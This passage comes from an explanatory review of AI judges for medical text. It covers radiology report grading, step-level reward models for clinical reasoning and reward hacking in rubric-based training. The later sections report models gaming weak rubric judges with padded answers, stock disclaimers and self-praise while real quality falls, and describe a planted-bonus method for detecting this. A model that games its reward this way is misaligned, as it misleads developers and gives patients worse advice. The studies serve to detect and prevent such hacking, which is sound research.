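A report with six matched findings, one significant error and two insignificant ones would score 6/9, or 0.67. In the team's prompt comparison on RadEval, GPT-4.1 mini had a tau of only 0.08 with this formula, compared with 0.37 with VERT. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude's tau with the GREEN prompt fell from 0.449 at low effort to 0.200 at high effort.

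Training on experts' scores helped, but only on similar reports. After training on RaTE-Eval, Qwen3-30B reached 0.578 on that set's test reports, above every other judge, but only 0.185 on RadEval. Results also varied with the type of scan, from 0.56 for CT to 0.36 for CT scans of blood vessels. A hospital should therefore test a judge on the types of scan it plans to use the judge for.

### Why the error counts are wrong

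On RadEval, most judges counted too many significant errors in reports where the experts found fewer than six, and too few where the experts found more. Suppose experts count 2 errors in one report and 10 in another, and a judge counts 4 and 7. The judge ranks the reports correctly, but a hospital that used its counts to release every report with at most three errors would reject the first one. A developer using the same counts would also underestimate how much better the first report is.

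Some of this pattern would probably appear even if a second radiologist replaced the judge. An expert who counts unusually few errors in a report has sometimes overlooked a few, so another reader will tend to find more. Similarly, another reader will tend to find fewer when the first count is unusually high. Comparing the judge's counts with a second radiologist's would show how much of the pattern is due to the judge.

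An experiment with inserted errors avoids this difficulty because the researchers know the true number of errors. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 add one to three false findings to reference reports in RaTE-Eval, or remove one to three real ones. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found only six implausible.

The judges detected most of the false findings, but every judge undercounted missing findings when there was more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and the GREEN prompt, the correlation between the number of errors inserted and the number detected was 0.91 for false findings and 0.75 for missing ones.

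The reference given to these judges contained the missing findings, whereas the judges in DeLucia and colleagues' study had to work out what was missing. These judges may have combined several omissions into one or stopped looking after the first. Prompting the judge to tick off every finding in the reference could test this explanation.

The judges also agreed less with the experts when counting rarer errors. On RadEval, the correlation was 0.52 to 0.59 for false and missing findings, but 0.26 to 0.47 for the other categories, which include findings in the wrong location, such as a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side.

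### Catching serious errors and ignoring harmless differences

A useful judge must also know which differences matter. In June 2026, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, tested this on ReEvalMed, a set of 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In 200 pairs, the candidate contains a clinically significant error. In the other 200, it differs from the reference only in harmless ways. Two scores describe the judge:

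- Discrimination is the share of the 200 serious cases that the judge calls significant.
- Robustness is the share of the 200 harmless cases that it calls insignificant.

These examples come from the test's guide to errors of location:

| Reference | Candidate | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| left-sided rib fractures | right rib fractures | Significant |
| left retrocardiac opacity | opacity behind the heart on the left side | Insignificant |

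In one pair, the rib fractures are described on opposite sides of the patient, so a judge that misses the change loses a point on discrimination. In the other pair, "retrocardiac" and "behind the heart" mean the same thing, so a judge that flags the difference as a serious error loses a point on robustness.

Neither score means much without the other. A judge that calls every difference significant gets 100% for discrimination and 0% for robustness, and is useless for finding the reports that need correction. Several real judges come close to this:

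| Judge | Discrimination | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% | 64.0% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 70.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100.0% | 23.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 52.3% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0% | 9.0% | 29.0% |
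| Flags everything (hypothetical) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Low robustness would cause many false alarms in a hospital, where most reports contain no serious error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error and the other 900 differ from the reference only in harmless ways. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.1 would catch about 99 of the serious errors and raise 518 false alarms, so only 16% of its warnings would be correct. Claude would catch about 92 and raise 144 false alarms, so 39% of its warnings would be correct. Radiologists who had to check GPT-5.1's warnings might soon stop reading them.

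Lu and colleagues also had the judges work in two passes, first listing the differences and then rating each one. This raised GPT-5.1's robustness to 69.5% while its discrimination fell only to 95.0%, but Claude's robustness fell to 51.0%. A developer would have to test both methods on the model in question.

### How far to trust the two scores

BLEU, an old metric that counts the words and phrases two texts share, scored 19% on both discrimination and robustness at the cutoff that best balanced the two, which is far worse than chance. Reversing all its verdicts would give 81% on both, a higher average than six of the eight language models in the table.

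For example, changing "left-sided" to "right" in the description of the rib fractures alters the diagnosis but leaves most of the wording intact, whereas the harmless description of the opacity replaces most of the words. A judge could therefore do well on this test by treating small edits as serious and large ones as harmless, regardless of their meaning. Adding harmless one-word changes and serious errors with heavy rewording would remove this shortcut.

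The line between serious and harmless changes is also debatable. The guide treats the change from "a possible infiltrate is suggested" to "an infiltrate is likely present" as harmless. An infiltrate is a shadow that may mean pneumonia, and some doctors might prescribe antibiotics for a likely one but not for a possible one. A cautious judge that flags this change would score lower on robustness, even though its decision is defensible.

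Lu and colleagues trained small judges on 4,000 artificial pairs, half with serious errors and half with harmless changes. MedGemma-4B's average rose from 29.0% to 77.8%, with discrimination of 75.5% and robustness of 80.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions for making the training pairs after analyzing the test cases. The team told it not to copy or paraphrase the cases, but the training still matched the test's definition of a serious error unusually closely, so the gain may be smaller on other reports.

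The ranking of judges also depends on the test. CRIMSON, a judge trained to weigh the severity of errors, scored 75.0% for discrimination and 80.5% for robustness on ReEvalMed, compared with GREEN's 53.5% and 41.5%. But Bologna and colleagues found that GREEN agreed better with the experts than CRIMSON did on both RadEval and RaTE-Eval. The two teams ran the judges with different underlying models, which may explain some of the reversal, but the tests also measure different abilities. A developer who wants to rank report-writing models could start with agreement on RadEval or RaTE-Eval, while a hospital that wants warnings about dangerous reports should look first at discrimination and robustness.

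## Can a judge find the faulty step in a chain of clinical reasoning?

A model can reach the right diagnosis through a step that could kill the patient. In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and a swollen calf. Her notes mention a severe allergic reaction to the contrast dye used in CT scans. A doctor asks a model for the most likely diagnosis, and the model reasons in four steps.

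| Step (invented example) | Sound? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sudden breathlessness and a swollen calf suggest a clot in the lungs. | Yes | 0.95 |
| 2. A CT scan with contrast dye is safe for her and will show the clot. | No | 0.20 |
| 3. Pneumonia is less likely, because she has no fever or cough. | Yes | 0.90 |
| 4. The diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. | Yes | 0.97 |

A judge that checks only the final answer gives full marks because step 4 matches the key. If a developer trains the model on those marks, the training rewards step 2 as much as the other steps.

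A process reward model scores each step separately, and the last column shows scores that a good one might give. Developers of medical versions often score the whole chain by its lowest-scoring step, here 0.20. The average, 0.76, would hide the mistake. *MAPLE* (2026), a training method for medical reasoning, uses the lowest score because one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) similarly counts a mathematical solution as correct only if every step is correct. However, this rule makes a judge more likely to wrongly reject longer chains. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, would reject 18% of sound ten-step chains.

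### Checking each step against the literature

To train a process reward model, developers need a label for every step, and physicians' time is expensive. A common shortcut from mathematics is to have a model finish the reasoning several times from each step. The step's label is then

label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (all continuations)

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Med-PRM* that scoring a step by how often its continuations reach the right answer undervalues sound steps in difficult questions. In one of their cases, a woman has double vision and an overactive thyroid. The solver correctly suspects thyroid eye disease in its first two steps but later blames overactive nerves and picks the wrong answer. This scoring method gave the two sound steps labels of 0.125 or less because their continuations rarely reached the right answer.

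The opposite mistake, giving an unsafe step a high label, is more dangerous. In the invented example, nearly every continuation from step 2 would still end in "pulmonary embolism", so the unsafe step would get a label near 1. This happens because the shortcut labels each step using the final answer.

Med-PRM instead retrieves clinical guidelines and medical literature relevant to the question. A large language model reads these documents, the question and the correct answer, then labels each step as right or wrong. Med-PRM then trains an 8-billion-parameter model to predict those labels without seeing the correct answer. The training data cost less than $20.

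Medical experts labelled 180 steps to check the method. On easy questions, the Med-PRM labels correlated with the experts' at 0.74 and the shortcut's at 0.64. On hard questions, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.34. The steps came from only six questions, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the shortcut's large drop on hard questions is to be expected because it relies on reaching the right answer.

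Yun and colleagues then used Med-PRM to choose among 64 answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In the weighted vote, each answer's score is the sum of the scores of the chains that reached it.

| Solver | Average single answer | Majority vote | Vote weighted by Med-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 74.9% | 78.2% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.9% |
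| Meerkat 8B | 66.7% | 76.0% | 80.4% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 13.5 points includes the benefit of voting, which needs no reward model. Med-PRM adds 3.4 to 4.3 points over voting alone. Both figures measure final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether Med-PRM would reject an unsafe step in a chain that ends correctly. The 180 expert labels are better evidence on that question.

Med-PRM retrieves its documents once, before it starts checking. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that can search again whenever it meets a doubtful claim. It needed an eighth as many sampled answers as earlier reward models to reach the same accuracy. But it gives one verdict and a written explanation for the whole chain, and its training labels also cover whole chains. If those labels only reflect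 the final answer, it would learn to approve the chain in the example. Like Med-PRM, *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step. It uses rubrics for evidence-based medicine, such as how well the model appraises its search results.

### How MedPRMBench plants its errors

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can find the faulty steps. The benchmark, first released in April 2026, has 6,500 questions. Each comes with one correct chain of reasoning and one containing planted errors, giving 13,000 chains and 113,910 labelled steps. In one flawed chain, the solver invents a blood test result at step 5, relies on it in steps 8 and 9, and still correctly diagnoses an immature teratoma, a type of tumour.

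The questions come from seven public medical sets. The team kept only the questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong in at least four of eight attempts. One set includes experts' reasoning. For the other six, AI models wrote the reasoning, and the team kept the first readable chain that reached the correct answer. A chain can reach the correct answer and still contain an unsafe step, so the physicians' later review was essential.

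Next, the team marked which steps were critical to safety and which had to come before others. Language models then rewrote the chains to introduce chosen types of error, such as removing a safety check, changing a dose or reversing the order of events. A program compared each rewritten chain with the original to find the altered steps.

The 14 error types build on PRMBench, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning. Seven keep their PRMBench names but have clinical content, two have new clinical definitions, and five have no counterpart in PRMBench. The last column shows how often a process reward model that the team trained on similar chains caught each type.

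| Error type | Origin | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | Adapted | An MRI for obvious appendicitis | 94.6% |
| Circular logic | Adapted | Blaming hypertension on high blood pressure | 91.5% |
| Unsound evidence | Redefined | Obsolete diagnostic criteria | 67.2% |
| Contradiction | Adapted | "No fever", then "persistent fever" | 71.3% |
| Wrong context | Redefined | An adult dose for a child | 81.0% |
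| False confidence | Adapted | Calling a high potassium result normal | 86.3% |
| Missed safety risk | New | Strong anti-inflammatories with warfarin, a blood thinner | 68.8% |
| Invented information | New | A "normal" kidney test nobody did | 86.4% |
| Wrong timing | New | Clot-dissolving drugs too late after a stroke | 73.6% |
| Missing prerequisite | Adapted | Contrast dye with no kidney check | 53.4% |
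| Distraction | Adapted | Following an irrelevant job history | 95.5% |
| Dismissed alternative | Adapted | Allowing only one of two accepted treatments | 96.8% |
| Wrong quantity | New | Milligrams for micrograms | 97.5% |
| Narrow diagnosis | New | Considering only the heart in chest pain | 84.9% |

This model catches missing prerequisites, unsound evidence and missed safety risks least often. An overlooked allergy can fall under any of these three types, so the model would be more likely to notice a unit error than the dye allergy in the invented example. Missing prerequisites are probably the hardest to catch because the chain may omit one without stating anything false.

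Each flawed chain also has a severity grade from minor to critical. A rule assigns the grade based on the share of steps affected and the importance of the targeted step. In tests of radiology reports, by contrast, experts decide which errors are clinically significant. The rule put 97.3% of the flawed chains in the top two grades, so the grades can't be used to test whether a judge distinguishes serious errors from trivial ones.

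### What the 86 physicians checked

Physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 candidate questions, and a second physician nearly always checked the first one's work. The reviewers found errors in the supposedly correct reasoning in 12.2% of the review records. The rate was 17.7% for reasoning by experts and 5.3% for reasoning by models.

Two physicians independently labelled the flawed chain for each of 1,000 candidates. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69. Both saw the same proposed labels and could accept them, which probably raised their agreement.

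The team adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three AI models supported it, and dropped 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed that vote. Dropping them may have removed some of the errors that are hardest for models to recognise. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro voted on some of the corrections and were later evaluated on the same test.

The review still made the labels more useful for training. Without it, the share of faulty steps that the team's reward model caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of correct chains with a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

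### How the judges scored

The main score is macro F1 over two labels, "faulty" and "correct". HealthBench also uses macro F1 to test its judge. A judge that labels every step "correct" scores 38.5.

| Judge | Type | Score | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General | 75.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 73.7 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| QwQ-32B | General | 39.0 | 85.7% | 15.9% |
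| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Medical | 57.9 | 39.9% | 75.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | Medical | 46.8 | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematical reward model | 62.7 | 31.7% | 94.5% |
| Med-PRM | Medical reward model | 56.1 | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| The team's model (8 billion parameters) | Trained on similar chains | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% |

QwQ-32B catches more faulty steps than GPT-5.4, but only because it rejects almost everything. Med-PRM also rejects too much, though to a lesser degree. It may have been at a disadvantage, because the input Zheng and colleagues describe contains the question and the steps but no retrieved documents.

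As with the radiology judges, GPT-5.4's false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where faulty steps are probably much rarer than in these flawed chains. If one step in ten were faulty instead of about one in three, and GPT-5.4's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

The scores by error type are less informative for the general models, because each score covers every step in any chain that contains that error type. The leading general models did worst on chains with redundant steps (64.5 on average) and best on those with dismissed alternatives (74.6). But a chain with a missed safety risk usually contains other errors too, and a judge can score well by finding those. The team's own model, for example, scored 85.1 on chains with missed safety risks but caught only 68.8% of the unsafe steps.

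The overall score can also hide progress on safety. A model trained without any examples of missed safety risks caught a smaller share of unsafe steps, by 20.2 points, than a model trained on the same number of examples with those cases included, but its overall score was only 0.57 lower.

### Does the skill carry over to mathematics?

Without any further training, the team's model scored 64.3 on PRMBench and 55.3 on ProcessBench, another mathematical test. It ranked fourth among ten reward models on both, and the other nine had trained on mathematics or general reasoning. Before its medical training, it had scored 29.6 and 10.8.

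Zheng and colleagues describe the transfer between mathematics and medicine as asymmetric, because the best mathematical reward model they could test caught only 31.7% of the medical errors. The asymmetry holds on ProcessBench, where their own model caught 53.1% of the errors, but not on PRMBench, where it caught only 24.7%.

The base model also matters. After the same medical training, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on MedPRMBench (87.2) but only 25.2 on ProcessBench, so medical examples alone don't explain the good mathematical results. The Qwen model may already have been good enough at mathematics and needed only training in labelling steps.

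### Planted errors and natural ones

A designer who plants errors knows where each one is, can produce enough examples of a rare but dangerous error, and can compare two chains that are otherwise nearly the same. Physicians have to find natural errors, and they may disagree. But a planted error may leave traces that a natural one wouldn't.

MedPRMBench tested for such traces with a simple program that saw only the wording of one step at a time, without the question or the rest of the chain. Given a sound step and a faulty step of the same length and position, the program would rank the sound one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, since a false medical statement can be recognisable by itself.

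A second check had a more worrying result. When the team replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the reasoning unchanged, its trained model kept the same verdict on 96.7% of the steps. Even on steps that ignored the patient's circumstances, it kept 96.6% of its verdicts. The reasoning often repeats details from the question, so the model may not always need the question itself. But in the invented example, only the woman's notes mention her allergy, and a judge that doesn't use them can't identify the scan as dangerous.

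The model also wrongly rejects 4.8% of the correct steps in flawed chains. At that rate, about a third of the fully correct chains, which average 8.4 steps, should contain a false alarm, but only 2% do. The model may be rejecting sound steps because they follow from a planted error, which would be reasonable, or it may have learned to recognise chains that a language model has edited. It catches a larger share of the errors in experts' reasoning (81.3%) than in models' reasoning (69.1%). The team takes this as evidence that errors in generated text aren't easier to spot, but a sentence by a language model may stand out more among a doctor's sentences.

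Real mistakes resemble some of the planted types. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, an analysis of DeepSeek R1, reports that the model once recommended surgery for a blocked limb artery and skipped the blood thinner that should come first. In another case, it chose a textbook cause for a newborn's vomiting although the timing didn't fit. The second error is harder to plant by changing one fact, because the model gave too much weight to true information.

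Other fields have the same difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants only one error of each of four types in each copy of a scientific paper, to keep the copies closer to real papers, but acknowledges that the mix may still differ from natural errors. Even a close match may not be enough for training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models made on their own, yet training on them didn't teach the models to correct those mistakes. Judging another model's reasoning is a different task, so this result may not apply to judges.

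Success on planted errors also doesn't guarantee better choices among real answers. The team's model beats Med-PRM by 30 points on MedPRMBench. But when the team used it to weight votes on MedQA, with the same three solvers as Yun and colleagues, it improved on majority voting by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, while Med-PRM improved on it by 3.4 to 4.3. Med-PRM was trained on a solver's actual mistakes and had access to documents, either of which might explain its advantage. The comparison doesn't show which model is better at finding unsafe steps, because it measures only final answers.

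To test whether judges that find planted errors also find natural ones, researchers could start with errors that physicians have already annotated. About 1,950 review records (12.2%) had errors in the supposedly correct reasoning before any were planted, and the team says that its public files keep the physicians' original annotations.

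## What happens when a model is trained to please the judge?

A judge can do well on a fixed test and still be a bad guide for training. The test contains answers collected in advance, so the judge's result depends mostly on how it grades common kinds of answers. Training pushes the model toward whatever answers the judge scores highly. If the judge overrates one rare kind of answer, the fault barely affects its test result, but training can make that kind of answer common. The model then raises its score without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking.

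### How a small bonus for length goes wrong

Best-of-n selection can have the same effect without any training. Suppose a solver gives three kinds of answers about the young man with the collapsed lung. The judge scores their quality perfectly but adds half a point for every 100 words.

| Answer (invented example) | How often | Quality | Words | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the pneumothorax and says what to do | 30% | 8 | 100 | 8.5 |
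| Vague | 69% | 5 | 100 | 5.5 |
| Padded, with the pneumothorax buried in a long list | 1% | 3 | 1,300 | 9.5 |

When two answers are of different kinds, the judge picks the better one 95% of the time, because few pairs include a padded answer. No judge in Med-RewardBench came close to that accuracy. But the judge always picks a padded answer when there is one, and the more answers it can choose from, the more likely it is that at least one is padded.

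| Answers to choose from | Chance that the judge picks a padded one | Judge's average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 8% | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 47% | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.4 | 3.4 |

Choosing among eight answers helps a lot, but choosing among 64 gives a worse result than taking the solver's first answer, even though the judge's average score keeps rising. A developer who watched only that score would keep increasing the number of answers.

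Training a model to please the judge can do more damage than using the judge to select answers, because training changes the model itself. Once padded answers are common, the model will start to produce even longer ones, and the judge will score those higher still.

### Training on a rubric

Because no program can check free-text answers against a key, developers often train models on rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, set out the standard form of this method, called rubric-based reinforcement learning. Every question has its own rubric, and training repeats four steps:

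1. The model writes several answers to a question, typically 8 or 16.
2. A judge reads each answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.
3. A program turns the marks into a score. One version adds the weights of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, then divides by the total weight. HealthBench's formula is similar.
4. An update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

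The usual update method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the best one has an advantage of 1.41. If they score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the best one has an advantage of 1.73. When the answers would otherwise score the same, one wrongly credited criterion worth 2% of the points can therefore push the model as hard as a real improvement.

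### A weak judge and a stricter panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's progress under this method is real. Three of them also co-wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They also ran both versions on science questions. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to regrade answers to 300 test questions throughout training.

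The two training judges look fairly similar on a fixed test. Against medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2, about the same as the panel members. The difference between the two judges became much larger during training.

| Training step | Weak judge: panel's score | Weak judge: HealthBench | Strong judge: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
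| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

GPT-4o-mini's score for the model kept rising almost to the end of training, while the panel's levelled off about halfway through. The HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 gave on 1,000 conversations, also diverged from GPT-4o-mini's. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper's table gives 19%, but its text gives 25%), though it still finished above the untrained model.

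The team also looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. With the weak judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of these credits early in the medical run and 65% by the end. Wrong credits had made up only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers. With the strong judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Under the weak judge, rejection rates rose by about the same amount for larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

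Some of the increase might have occurred without hacking. A judge that sometimes gives the same answer different marks will always produce a few false new credits, and these become a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But random errors alone wouldn't make the judge's average score keep climbing while the panel's stayed flat.

Across all four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrong credits into three kinds:

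| The judge's error | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a chest drain and a repeat X-ray, but the answer mentions only the X-ray |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice not to send the patient home, but the answer says only that the finding is serious |
| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the dose of a blood thinner, but the answer discusses blood thinners in general |

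The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A stronger judge therefore seems to have the same weaknesses to a smaller degree.

A panel of three leading models is expensive to run, so the team also tested a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four runs, it followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could use the peak in likelihood to decide when to stop training.

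### Why criteria that ask for content are easy to exploit

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. After the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, first with the rubric and then without it. On the 432 questions where both comparisons had a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained model 373 times with the rubric and the untrained model 355 times without it. (The percentages in the paper's text differ slightly from these counts.)

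Without the rubric, the panel's average rating for completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6 out of 7, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The safety rating hardly changed. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list ten facts that an answer should include, but can't foresee every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. An extra sentence may earn points for a listed fact, and usually loses none if it is wrong.

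Adding safety disclaimers was an especially easy way for the model to earn points. It met 26% of the criteria for disclaimers before training and 60% afterwards, the largest gain for any type of criterion. Over the same period, its success rate on criteria that forbid something, such as inventing eligibility rules, fell from 59% to 53%. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that the balance of criteria in the rubrics caused the decline.

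The instructions for the comparison without the rubric may also have affected its result, because the judges had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it penalizes what the training had encouraged. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench's questions, compared with 1.02 on the study's own.

### Is adding up the criteria the problem?

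*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the damage to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets points for easy extras make up for missing the decision that matters.

Before any training, the team tested this by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points by which a harmless paraphrase changed it.

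They then trained Qwen3-4B and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The training didn't use these consensus criteria.

| Training method | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
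|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, plus a criterion on staying in scope | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, plus the criterion on scope | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half, even though it already penalized very long answers. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in text. Halving the length limit hardly helped.

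ProRubric, the proposed remedy, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

where each q is 1 if the answer complies with that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. One zero makes the whole group zero. In practice, the judge reads a rewritten description of the group and gives a single verdict. Each description also ends with a failure clause, such as treating an emergency as non-urgent, which cancels the group's points.

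For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency, possible causes, tests and clear communication. An answer that explains whiplash well but doesn't send the patient for urgent care gets nothing for the first group. It can still earn points from the other three, so the method only reduces how much those points can make up for missing the emergency.

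On the fever question, the ProRubric model answered in 5,277 characters and met both criteria. Across all the questions, however, it recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 appropriateness points that training on the sum had lost. In the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

The table also has evidence for both explanations of the damage. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 points, which supports the case against summing them. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion on answering the question and staying in scope recovered 8.2 points, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics leave out important faults. That second gain may be inflated, because the added criterion resembles what the appropriateness test checks. Both explanations are probably partly right, because ProRubric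 with the extra criterion did better than either change alone.

A simpler method did even better on appropriateness, raising the score to 66.3. The team fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model on ready-made answers, each chosen from six because it had the highest rubric score. The fine-tuned model matched ProRubric's HealthBench coverage, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's stayed level. Developers who want a model to give good consultation answers have reason to compare the two methods before adopting ProRubric.

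On a common scale, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The drop may be largest in medicine because an answer can easily earn points by naming a medical item. But four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of its rubrics.

### Planting a weakness to see when hacking starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known weakness to the judge so that they could see when it began. The model's training score was the judge's normal score, plus 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Hacking is visible when the total keeps rising while the normal score stalls or falls.

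They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a general set of instructions, with four habits on each. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. These are the medical ones:

| Habit that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | Final HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Certain stock phrases | 91 | 44.4 |
| A warm, polite closing | 68 | 43.2 |
| Praising its own answer | 460 | 36.1 |

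The untrained model scored 42.8, so training with the self-praise bonus made it worse. The polite closing probably spread early because good answers already had one about as often as poor answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training took longer to reinforce it. A short training run could miss a weakness that is slow to appear.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It sees the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compared answers from early and late in training, and placed the start within 7 steps of the reference in all three medical runs. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed all three. One friendly closing looks harmless, and only the comparison shows that nearly every answer has acquired it. But the planted habits leave recognisable phrases,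 and advice that becomes steadily vaguer would probably be harder to detect.

### Did physicians confirm that the answers got worse?

In the first two studies, only AI judges graded the trained models' answers. The medical experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' study labelled answers by older GPT-4 models. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, physicians wrote the criteria, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them. On HealthBench's own test of judges, DeepSeek agreed with physicians slightly less than the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65). The gap was widest on criteria about how complex a response should be (0.45 against 0.57), which may matter for such long answers.

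Appropriateness scores also fell under other judges, but by different amounts. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 33.7 to 14.4 after training on the sum. The fall was only 8.2 points with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, compared with 28.1 points with DeepSeek. A developer who checks a model with a judge from the same family as its training judge may therefore miss most of the decline.

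In Wang and colleagues' study, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from. They agreed well on whether the planted habit was present (weighted kappa 0.87), but their agreement doesn't show whether the medical advice had become worse.

In *CLR-voyance*, the surgeons and the family doctors both preferred a rubric-trained model to its untrained version. The trained model also wrote long answers, which clinicians often favour, so the result doesn't rule out hacking. Still, physicians might not rate trained models as poorly as the AI judges did. A blind comparison by physicians of a model's answers from before and after training would settle this for that model.

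### What a benchmark would need

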